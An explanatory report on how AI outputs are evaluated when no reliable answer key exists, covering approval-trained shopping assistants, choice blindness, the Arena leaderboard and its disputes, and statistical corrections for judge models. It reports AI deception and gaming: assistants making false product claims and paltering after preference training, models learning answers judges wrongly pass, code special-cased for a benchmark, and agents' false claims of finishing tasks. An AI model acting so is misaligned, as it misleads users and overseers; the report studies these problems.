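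The assistants came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A larger language model playing the customer gave the "human" feedback used to train them. Training raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%.

It also made the assistants much less truthful. When the data did not show whether the cheapest product had the feature, one assistant claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the data showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, but the data did not include the screen type for two of the three models. Before training, the assistant told the customer that this information was missing, but afterwards it said that those two could offer "superior picture quality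 with deeper blacks".

To test whether training had confused the assistant about the facts, the researchers compared its claims with its own probability estimates. Let y be 1 if the assistant claims that a statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false, and let p be the probability that it gives the statement in a separate multiple-choice question. The Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y. If the claims have nothing to do with the probabilities, r is 0 and the index is 1. An assistant that always claims what it rates as probable scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, because the formula ignores the sign of r. The index rose by 0.285 after training. The assistant had mainly become less likely to report what its own estimates implied, though a multiple-choice question is only an indirect way to find those estimates.

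A judge model also labelled four kinds of misleading language. Paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, rose by 57.8%. Unverified claims rose by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words, such as "many experts say", by 26.8%. These figures are less certain than those for false claims about products, because people hardly agreed about the labels (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18). On a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios, the increases were only about 8% to 10%.

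Paltering also became more harmful. In this shop, buying a product that lacks the required feature is worth −1, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product is worth 1. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 on this scale before training and 0.89 afterwards.

### Preferences that people don't remember

Approval is also unreliable because people may hold their preferences only weakly. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot responses in each of 20 pairs. After some choices, Wu showed participants the response they had chosen and asked for a reason, but on four of the 20 trials secretly showed them the rejected response instead. Participants failed to point out the switch in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never pointed it out, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

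Some people gave reasons that fitted only the response they had rejected. Given a pair of responses explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant rejected the response that said Lucifer is a planet, then praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

The experiment shows that a plausible reason is poor evidence of a firm preference. It doesn't measure how many preference labels are wrong, because participants made their real choices before the switch and couldn't compare the two responses again on the second page. Questionnaires and the content of their reasons also suggested that 40% of participants had some awareness of the switches.

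Wu then reversed some of the labels in the larger dataset to see what unreliable preferences would do to a reward model. Suppose that a share p of judges prefer response A to response B, and that random errors reverse a share s of the labels. The share of labels favouring A becomes

1/2 + (1 − 2s)(p − 1/2)

If p is 0.8 and s is 0.3, the share falls from 80% to 62%. A is still ahead, so a reward model can rank the pair correctly, but by a smaller margin. This is why the damage barely shows up in the usual test, which counts how often the reward model ranks pairs correctly. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses was much more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

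The correlation between length and score rose as the labels got worse, from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. With half reversed, the labels contained no information about preference. The response that the corrupted model scored highest out of 64 was then no better than one chosen at random, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's score for its top choice still rose with every increase in the number of responses.

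The labelling mistakes people actually make may do more damage than random ones. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that were closest in quality nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. People are most likely to waver on close pairs, and if they then favour the longer or more confident response, collecting more labels will not cancel the error. Judge models were inconsistent too, and the typical one switched its choice 91.4% of the time when a user said the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider.

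### What helps

More time should help, because a judge who checks more answers relies less on appearance. In the opening example, checking half the answers instead of a quarter would lower the false-positive rate after training from 75% to 50%. Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits, so they did not measure how much extra time helps. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for their reading questions, which suggests that people can do the task given enough time. On harder material, specialists may need help as well as time. In Huang and colleagues' study, specialists checked research reports far more accurately when they audited evidence gathered by verification agents than when they worked alone.

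A check is less useful if the model has learned to pass it during training. The programming evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could run any test they liked, but they mostly wrote simple ones, like those used for the training reward. Tests with large or unusual inputs would probably have caught more errors. An evaluator can also take tests from a source the developers did not use in training.

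Asking separately about correctness and appeal makes a score easier to interpret, but it doesn't make people better at detecting errors. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only about correctness and paid them for accurate verdicts, but the evaluators were still misled. Trust ratings can't replace accuracy tests either. In Naveed and Fain's study, the accuracy-focused chatbot did better than the ordinary version in the automated test, but its average trust rating was 0.52 points lower. It is safer to ask people about appeal and measure correctness with an answer key, a test or a different group of judges.

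The best-supported remedy is to ask people for ratings after they have used the output. *RLHS* (Liang et al.) changed the feedback in its simulated shop so that the customer learned whether the product met the requirement before rating the assistant. An assistant trained on immediate ratings can raise them by making a product sound better than it is. That no longer works if the customer already knows the outcome, because the outcome comes from the product data, not the assistant's description.

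They then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 real people, who made simulated purchases and rated the assistant before and after learning the outcome.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
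| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given before the outcome were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. The study used ten shopping scenarios with scripted answers, and both assistants were trained on feedback from a language model, so the size of the benefit may differ in a real shop.

Measuring the results people get from using outputs can also show that a difference in approval matters little. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people each revise emails with feedback from one of their four chatbots. A judge model graded the final emails without information about which chatbot had helped, and the quality grades did not differ significantly between the groups. The emails were simple, so a harder task might have revealed a difference.

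This approach works best when the outcome is quick and easy to see. A shopper soon finds out whether a television has the right screen, but a research idea that looks good may take months to test. Simulating the outcome is faster, though the feedback is only as accurate as the simulation.

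## Rankings built from public votes

On the website Arena, people judge answers to their own questions, usually before acting on them. A visitor writes a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had collected more than 240,000 votes by early 2024.

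The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to calculate each AI model's rating from the votes. In July 2025, Arena reported in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the site discards votes on surplus copies of the most common prompts (about 10% of votes) and votes from conversations in which the visitor tried to find out a model's identity (less than 4%). People can vote dishonestly to promote a model, and Arena uses automated checks to detect this.

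### What a vote measures

A vote records which of two answers the person who wrote the prompt preferred after reading both. Someone who asks for a bread recipe votes before baking, and someone who asks a factual question may not know the answer. Arena's overall rating averages these votes across its visitors and their prompts. A law firm may care about very different prompts, so Arena also publishes rankings by occupation and one for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts.

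Chiang and colleagues found that the public's votes agreed well with experts' ratings. This agreement may depend on the task, because general readers and experts disagreed about the prompted AI excerpts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of literary writing.

Because ratings are relative, only the "both are bad" votes show whether answers are good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that did not change during that time. Among the 14 pairs of models that were compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher, so a changing audience can't explain the whole rise. Although people's standards rose, their preferences between the same two models held steady, with no trend in 2024 in the stronger model's share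 of the votes that picked a winner.

Differences at the top of the ranking can be tiny. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing two votes, or 0.003% of a Chatbot Arena dataset, moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place ahead of another version of GPT-4. GPT-4-0125-preview had lost both votes to a small open model. The researchers chose those two votes for their influence, and removing two at random would rarely matter. Still, the result means the top two models were practically tied.

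### Publishing only the best result

Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good variants of a model, and each variant's rating has a standard error of 10 points because of chance differences in the prompts and voters it gets. The highest of ten normal draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so if the developer publishes only the best rating, it will be about 15 points too high on average. With 27 variants, the excess would be about 20 points. A 15-point lead corresponds to winning only 52% of votes, but it can move a model up several places when many models have similar ratings.

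If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, as with best-of-N selection. New votes reduce the part that is due to chance. The average excess falls to about 8 points if the winner receives as many votes after its release as before and the ranking pools them, and it disappears if the ranking discards the earlier votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that several companies could benefit from this. They examined about 2 million battles (pairs of answers that people voted on) involving 243 models. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main site. Including variants on the vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. They could not see the private variants' scores, so could not measure how much any company had gained.

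To test the effect directly, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where many of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers' simulation is less informative, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, and the size of the gain depends on how much they assumed scores vary.

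### Unequal access to data

Developers can also learn from the prompts that Arena sends to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. They observed that a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up.

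To see whether Arena data helps, they trained copies of a model on different mixtures of it and other examples, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data gave little benefit on other tasks, which suggests the model had adapted to the kinds of prompt people enter on Arena more than it had improved in general.

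Arena disputed much of the paper. It replied that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test models privately if capacity allowed. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It calculated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the ratings of the two identical Aya models had overlapping confidence intervals.

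The intervals overlap, as they should for identical models, but a developer who publishes selectively exploits this kind of noise. The dispute over the size of the gain is partly about the number of votes. If all 50 variants are equally good, a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points. The Aya-Vision-8B ratings had margins of about 21 points either way. At the usual 95% level, that means a standard error of about 11 points, which implies a gain of about 25 points from 50 equally good variants.

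Another disagreement comes from different definitions of "open" models. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models. The paper's own shares for open-weight models (29.7%) and fully open-source ones (8.9%) add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena's objection to the training experiment is stronger. The experiment used ArenaHard, which a judge model grades, so it doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the trained model's answers. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's ranking has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but this correlation may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data.

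### The Llama 4 case

In its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version that people could download was a different one.

LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version's answers were longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the released version, which came 32nd. It ranked behind older models such as GPT-4o, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*.

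More votes would not have corrected Meta's original Llama 4 entry, because they would only have measured the wrong model more precisely. Meta told reporters it experiments with many versions. Its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported.

LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, limited the leaderboard to models available to other people, but heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically forbade testing customised versions. In May 2025, a month after the case and *The Leaderboard Illusion*, LMArena (2025) published new rules. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score would be provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Since September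 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive.

Arena's April 2026 rules allow a model to appear on the leaderboard up to two weeks before its public release (Arena, 2026). The developer must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Developers can still test several private variants. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time. The 2026 rules include neither measure, though Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, which the researchers had also requested.

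### Subtracting length and formatting

In August 2024, the site introduced a way to estimate how models would rank if their answers had similar length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, call it style control. It adds measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model. For length alone, the equation is

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γz

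where β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, γ is the effect of length, and

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional. An extra 20 tokens gives z = 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The software estimates the strengths and γ together, and can separate them because answer lengths vary between battles. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the software attributes the difference to length.

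Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, a lead of 35 points. A's answers typically have 600 tokens and B's have 400, so z is 0.2. If γ is 0.5, length adds 0.1 to the log-odds, or about 17 points. A's adjusted lead is then about 18 points, which means A would win 52.5% of votes if both answers were equally long.

The full version also counts headers, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

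The adjustment can't remove the effect of anything it doesn't measure. Two answers of equal length and format can differ in how confidently they state a falsehood or how much they flatter the user. Arena has since tried a separate adjustment for emotional tone, but adjusting for a list of features is unlikely to cover every way an answer can be persuasive.

Style control may also discount real quality. An answer that works through a maths problem step by step is longer, but it may also be more likely to be right, and the adjustment then takes away some of the model's credit for its reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they hope to run randomised trials. The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying the adjustment by default to its ranking of search tools because style affected those votes differently. It publishes the text, vision,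 search and document rankings with and without style control, so readers can see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

### The case for public voting

The questions in a fixed test can end up in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorised answers. Arena's visitors keep writing new prompts, which developers can't fully collect in advance. By May 2025, the site had gathered more than 3 million votes on over 400 models, far more than a typical study with paid judges could afford. Other groups have adopted the method for specialised work. *DSArena* (2026) compares data-analysis reports and describes two earlier platforms, one for code completions and one for scientific questions.

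Fresh prompts prevent memorisation, but developers can still tune a model to the formats and topics that are popular on the site, a risk that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises. The rating is close to a held-out metric if the developer submits one finished model and has never trained on Arena data. The leaderboard ranks such models together with those whose developers optimised for the rating, either by choosing among private variants by their ratings or by training on Arena conversations.

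### The rankings in late 2026

Arena now sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. It raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* points out the conflict of interest. This conflict makes outside checks more important, though it doesn't prove that any ranking is biased. In May 2025, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July, but the April 2026 rules mention only "a fraction of the data".

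The votes have also changed. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats into battles between two models, and in May it started counting those votes. The prompts are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding, so a model's rating can change even if the model stays the same. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena corrects for both biases by adding variables to the rating model, as it does for style.

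Arena's ranking of AI agents, Agent Arena, launched in June 2026 and goes beyond votes by using evidence from people's behaviour, such as whether they download a file or ask for another attempt. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

At first, the index relied on users to object, so it missed failures they didn't notice. Since November, judge models from several companies have read each sampled session in full, and the index counts a failure only if most of them agree, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). Measured failure rates generally rose as a result, but the ranking stayed much the same. The judges may still make the same errors as each other, as Zhou's three judges did.

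In November, Arena also tied its agent scores to a fixed set of established models, so that a model's score doesn't fall just because newer ones are better. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar approach for "both are bad" votes. They used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much stricter people had become each month. Subtracting this estimate cut the average rise in a model's "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

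## Checks that can stand in for an answer key

A video game made from a written request has no answer key, because many different games could satisfy the request. But if the request says that enemies should attack from the west, anyone who plays the game can see whether they do. An evaluator can often break quality into properties like this one and test each of them, even without a reference for the whole output.

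*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test small strategy games that AI agents built from users' requests. A language model first reads the request and the game's design document and lists about ten behaviours that should occur. For a game that allows only fixed defences, two of these are that the player's builders can't make factories and that the first enemy wave arrives by the western ramp after about 30 seconds. An AI agent then plays the game six times, twice at each of three difficulty levels, while a program logs the state of every unit, including those the agent can't see. A judge model searches the six logs for each behaviour. A behaviour passes if the judge finds it in at least one log, and the game's score is the share of behaviours that pass.

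Someone has to play the game, because it can start without errors and still never send an enemy wave. It has to be played on more than one difficulty level, because the checklist covers both winning and losing, and an agent may win only on the easiest level and lose only on the hardest. If the agent never loses on any level, the game is too easy and fails the checklist item for defeat.

Passing an item on one success in six playthroughs is lenient. A behaviour that works in only 30% of playthroughs has an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of turning up at least once. The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it reports an absent behaviour as present in 5% of logs, and these errors are independent, the item passes 26% of the time. The score shows only that a behaviour can happen, not how reliably it does. The checklist also depends partly on a design document written by the system under test,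 so if the system misreads the request, the checklist can contain the same mistake.

### Starting at the boss fight

An agent that tests a game by playing it may never reach the final boss. *GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by editing the running game. Each test has a starting state, a short series of actions and an expected result. To test the boss, the program puts the player in the arena with the boss already there, makes the player attack and checks what happens.

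On 100 browser games, the method's verdicts matched the majority verdict of three human experts 92.2% of the time. An agent that played each game from the beginning, and had to continue until it had addressed every requirement, matched that verdict 58.8% of the time. The agent took about two hours, while the method took seven minutes.

The 92.2% is less impressive given that a program that passed every requirement would have scored about 81%. The method passed every requirement that the experts had passed, so all its errors were wrong passes, and 91.2% of its passes were correct. Together these figures imply that the experts had passed about 81% of the requirements, and that the method wrongly passed roughly 40% of those that the games failed. Jia and colleagues state that a pass means only that no test found a violation, and that the model-written tests can miss part of the specification.

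Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging a checker's accuracy on working behaviours with its accuracy on broken ones, so a checker that passes everything scores 50%. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites a study of 100 games built by AI agents in which tests that run the game's code reached a balanced accuracy of 92.59%. A judge model that watched videos of the games reached 78.41%.

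A game can pass every test and still be dull. In *Spec2Game* (2026), automatic scores for how well a game met its specification had a rank correlation of 0.779 with human scores. The correlation was 0.564 for visual quality and feedback to the player, although the people and the program were answering slightly different questions there. *AAAWorld* (2026) makes the same objection to automatic checks, and bases its benchmark on 11,794 ratings from people who played the games.

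Property checks also lose value once a developer optimises for them. The program in Gallego's study, for example, added a special branch for the one setting that the benchmark measured. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* proposes testing whether an improvement gained by optimising against one judge holds up in situations that the developer withheld, in separate checks in the game engine, and under human review. With a checklist of ten behaviours, a developer could use six during development and keep four for the end.

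### Planting errors

Evaluators rarely know which errors a judge missed. They can test the judge by inserting known faults into some outputs, mixing these with untouched outputs, and counting how many of the faults it finds. Huang and colleagues tested human specialists in a similar way by hiding claims with known answers in research reports.

If a team changes one fact in each of 50 summaries and the judge finds 40 of the changes, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. If the judge also found 12 real errors, the summaries probably contained about 15 (12/0.8), so it probably missed about three. The team also needs to test the judge on untouched summaries, because a judge that flagged every sentence would find all 50 changes.

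The estimate of three remaining errors is right only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. This is unlikely for a model trained on the judge's verdicts, because training discourages the errors the judge detects and leaves the others. The judge probably finds less than 80% of such a model's errors.

In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted larger faults in peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They deleted every other sentence, had a language model fill the gaps, reversed the overall verdict, or swapped in a response to a different task. They also cut some texts to about a tenth of their length and replaced others with versions a model wrote from a small part of the source, such as a paper's abstract. A metric failed a test if its average score did not fall significantly.

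Four judge models failed between 4 and 10 of the 37 tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, and all four of its failures involved the versions written from too little of the source. On a set of medical questions, it scored these versions 1.18 standard deviations higher than the original answers. Some of these versions may have been better, since a recent model may know the answer to a medical question without reading anything, so the result is not clear evidence of a serious flaw in the judge. Someone should confirm that a planted fault makes the output worse before counting it against a judge that misses it.

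### Correcting a judge with 200 labels

Planted errors show whether a judge misses errors, but not what share of a model's real outputs are good. Suppose a company has 10,000 generated answers and a judge model passes 80% of them. The company's experts only have time to read a random 200. The judge passes 78% of those 200 and the experts pass 65%, so the judge's pass rate is 13 points too high in this sample. Subtracting 13 points from 80% gives a corrected pass rate of 67%.

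Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimate as

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷ_j − Y_j)

Here p̂ is the judge's pass rate on the large set, and m is the number of outputs that the experts also grade. For each of these outputs, Ŷ_j is the judge's verdict and Y_j is the experts' verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's average error on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all the outputs.

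Its precision does depend on the judge. Let n be the size of the large set, p the judge's pass rate, a the share of outputs that the judge wrongly passes and b the share that it wrongly fails. The variance is

p(1 − p)/n + [a + b − (a − b)²]/m

Suppose the judge wrongly passed 15% of the 200 answers and wrongly failed 2%, which accounts for the 13-point difference. The first term is 0.8 × 0.2/10,000, or 0.000016, and the second is (0.17 − 0.0169)/200, or about 0.000766. The square root of their sum is 0.028, so the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61.5% to 72.5%. (Strictly, the formula assumes that the 200 are not among the 10,000, but the difference here is negligible.)

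Without the judge, the experts' labels would give an estimate of 65% with a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35/200), or 3.4 points. Reaching 2.8 points with labels alone would take about 290 of them, so the judge saves the experts about 90 readings, a useful but modest gain. Having the judge grade another 10,000 answers would barely help, since almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 expert-labeled answers. The uncorrected 80% has a standard error of only 0.4 points, so it looks far more trustworthy than it is.

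A worse judge can do harm. If it wrongly passed 20% and wrongly failed 7%, the correction would still be 13 points, but the standard error would be 3.6, more than with no judge at all. A tuned version of the method prevents this by giving the judge only partial weight:

θ̂ = (experts' pass rate) + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original estimate, 65 + (80 − 78) = 67, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's scores. The best λ in the original example is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 66.4% with a standard error of 2.7 points. In practice, evaluators estimate λ from the same data. Chen and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail labels, no method can be more precise than this one in large samples without further assumptions.

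The correction aligns the judge with the experts, who may be wrong themselves. If they approve answers that merely look careful, those answers will raise the corrected score.

### Why the correction expires

Suppose the company then trains its model to satisfy the judge, which passes 90% of the new answers. Subtracting the old 13 points gives 77%, an apparent gain of 10 points. But the model may have learned to write answers that the judge wrongly passes, as Zhou's model did. If the experts would still pass only 67% of the new answers, the judge's pass rate is now 23 points too high and the model hasn't improved. The company can find out only by having experts label a random sample of the new answers.

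An older correction seems to avoid the extra labelling. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is a standard way to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it makes mistakes. It uses the share of good answers that the judge passes, q₁, and the share of bad answers that it fails, q₀:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the original sample, the judge passed 126 of the 130 answers that the experts passed and failed 40 of the 70 that the experts failed, so q₁ is 0.969 and q₀ is 0.571. These values give 68.7% for the original 10,000 answers, close to the other estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that such a correction can remain unbiased when the new answers differ from the labelled ones, under an assumption about the judge that it calls "mild and realistic".

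The correction assumes that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, and training on the judge's verdicts is likely to make that assumption false. When the judge passes 90% of the new answers, the old values of q₁ and q₀ give a corrected rate of 87%, which is further from the true 67% than the result of simple subtraction. The denominator is only 0.54, so dividing by it nearly doubles any error in the numerator.

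A judge's error rates can differ even between two ordinary models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. On the biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the correction's denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. A judge that passed answers at random would have a denominator of 0, so Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using one correction for two models can even reverse a comparison, and in one of Fiedler's tests the estimate ranked the better model lower with high confidence. Fiedler therefore advises measuring the judge's error rates for each model before sharing a correction between them.

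### Information that two reviews share

Sometimes nobody can supply even 200 trusted labels. But if two people review a paper separately and both say that it lacks a control experiment, the most likely explanation is that it does. Peer prediction, a family of methods for encouraging honest reports when nobody can verify them, relies on this by rewarding each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's.

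Mutual information measures how much one report reveals about another. For reports X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ Pr(x, y) log [Pr(x, y) / (Pr(x) Pr(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible pairs of reports. If the reports are unrelated, Pr(x, y) equals Pr(x) Pr(y), every logarithm is zero and so is the sum. Imagine that half of all papers have a serious flaw and that each review says only "flawed" or "sound". If both reviewers are always right, one review reveals exactly what the other says, and the mutual information is 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2).

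If the first reviewer then reverses a random 10% of their verdicts, the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. Rewording the verdicts leaves it at 1 bit. No alteration can raise it unless the reviewer looks at the paper or the other review again, a result known as the data-processing inequality. This is because anyone who has the original review could make the same alteration themselves, so the altered version can't contain any information about the other review that the original didn't. Padding and a confident tone may impress a judge, but they add no information about the paper.

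Nobody can list every possible review with its probability, so a practical score has to estimate the mutual information. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs Judgments with No Gold Standard*, do this with GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. A language model first rewrites both reviews in a standard style, so that they don't match merely in tone. Another model then computes the probability of the reference review y twice, once after reading the candidate review x and once without it. The score is

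log Pr(y | x) − log Pr(y)

averaged over many papers. The reference can be any independent review, and it doesn't need to be a good one. A variant called GEM-S also shows the model the paper's abstract both times, so that a review earns nothing for repeating the abstract.

GEM-S scores for students' reviews had a rank correlation of 0.479 with an instructor's grades, slightly below the 0.537 of a GPT-4o judge. The judge was worse at penalizing invented reviews. When the researchers replaced real conference reviews with ones that a model had invented from the abstract alone, the judge's scores rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while GEM-S scores fell by 0.57. Adding the same empty sentences to every review also raised the judge's scores, by 0.1 standard deviations, but did not raise GEM's. But the judge was much more sensitive to missing text. Deleting every other sentence lowered its scores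 by 1.29 standard deviations and GEM's by only 0.40.

### Asking whether two texts have the same source

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) use a simpler method that needs no probabilities. They show a language model two responses and ask whether the two appear to come from the same source. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model labels correctly, plus the share of different-source pairs it labels correctly, minus 1. With shares of 80% and 90%, the score is 0.7. Random guessing scores 0 on average.

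They tested this score, GEM's approach and another mutual-information score on ten datasets. For each task, they prompted a model to respond in about 30 ways. Some responses were faithful to the source, while the "problematic" ones distorted it or were low-effort. They then checked whether pairs of faithful responses scored higher than pairs with one faithful and one problematic response. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that this happens for randomly chosen pairs, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

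On translation and summarisation, the AUC of the three scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.77. Even at 0.77, a score ranks almost a quarter of the pairs wrongly. A judge model that could read the source ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, so the three scores had only a modest advantage over it on unaltered texts. On peer reviews, the three scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.54, which is roughly chance or worse.

The advantage was clearer when the researchers altered the surface of the texts, for example by changing capital letters or adding strings of characters. On one summarisation dataset, the same-source score stayed above 0.70 under all four alterations, while the judge's result fell to between 0.54 and 0.67.

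Some results suggest that the score may be unreliable for checking facts. Summaries of news stories with invented conspiracy theories scored 0.623 on the same-source test, almost as high as the 0.636 for human-written summaries. They may have kept enough of the original story for the model to recognise it. The judge did far worse, giving the conspiracy theories 0.703 and the human summaries 0.234.

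### How an estimate can still be gamed

The data-processing inequality holds for the true mutual information, but the estimate can be wrong. If it can be off by up to ε in either direction, the original text may score ε too low and the altered one ε too high, so an alteration that adds no information can raise the score by up to 2ε. Optimisation will favour texts whose scores are most overestimated, and these may be unlike any that the researchers tested the estimator on.

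In their 2026 tests, Xu and colleagues reworded texts, padded them or changed their tone without adding information. GEM's average score rose significantly in 7 of 30 tests, compared with 18 to 26 for the four judge models. The same-source score did not rise significantly in any. But a metric that gave every text the same score would also pass all 30, and the same-source score missed the planted fault in 15 of 37 further tests. A new version of the score splits the reference into separate statements and checks whether the candidate supports each one. It passed all 30 manipulation tests and missed the planted fault in only three of the 37.

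The researchers chose all these manipulations in advance. They left to future work any test of a model that searches for weaknesses in a particular metric, as a model trained on that metric would.

A model can also raise the true mutual information without making its output more useful. A summary that includes every name and number in an article will share more information with any other summary of that article, but few people would want to read it. The inequality doesn't rule this out, because the extra details come from the source. Robertson and Koyejo say they did not test this kind of padding.

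### When both reviews are wrong

If two models have learned the same false claim about a drug, one model's mention of it makes the other's easier to predict, so the claim counts as shared information just as a true one would. The theory assumes that two reviews of a paper have nothing in common except the paper, but models with similar training data have much else in common. Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that if GPT-4o wrote every reference review, the method might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score. They therefore require references that contain information originally written by people.

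Mutual information also stays the same if every verdict is reversed. A reviewer who calls every flawed paper sound and every sound paper flawed gives as much information as one who is always right, because a reader could reverse the verdicts. In Xu and colleagues' 2026 tests, reversing the reviews' verdicts did not significantly lower the same-source score on two of the three peer-review datasets.

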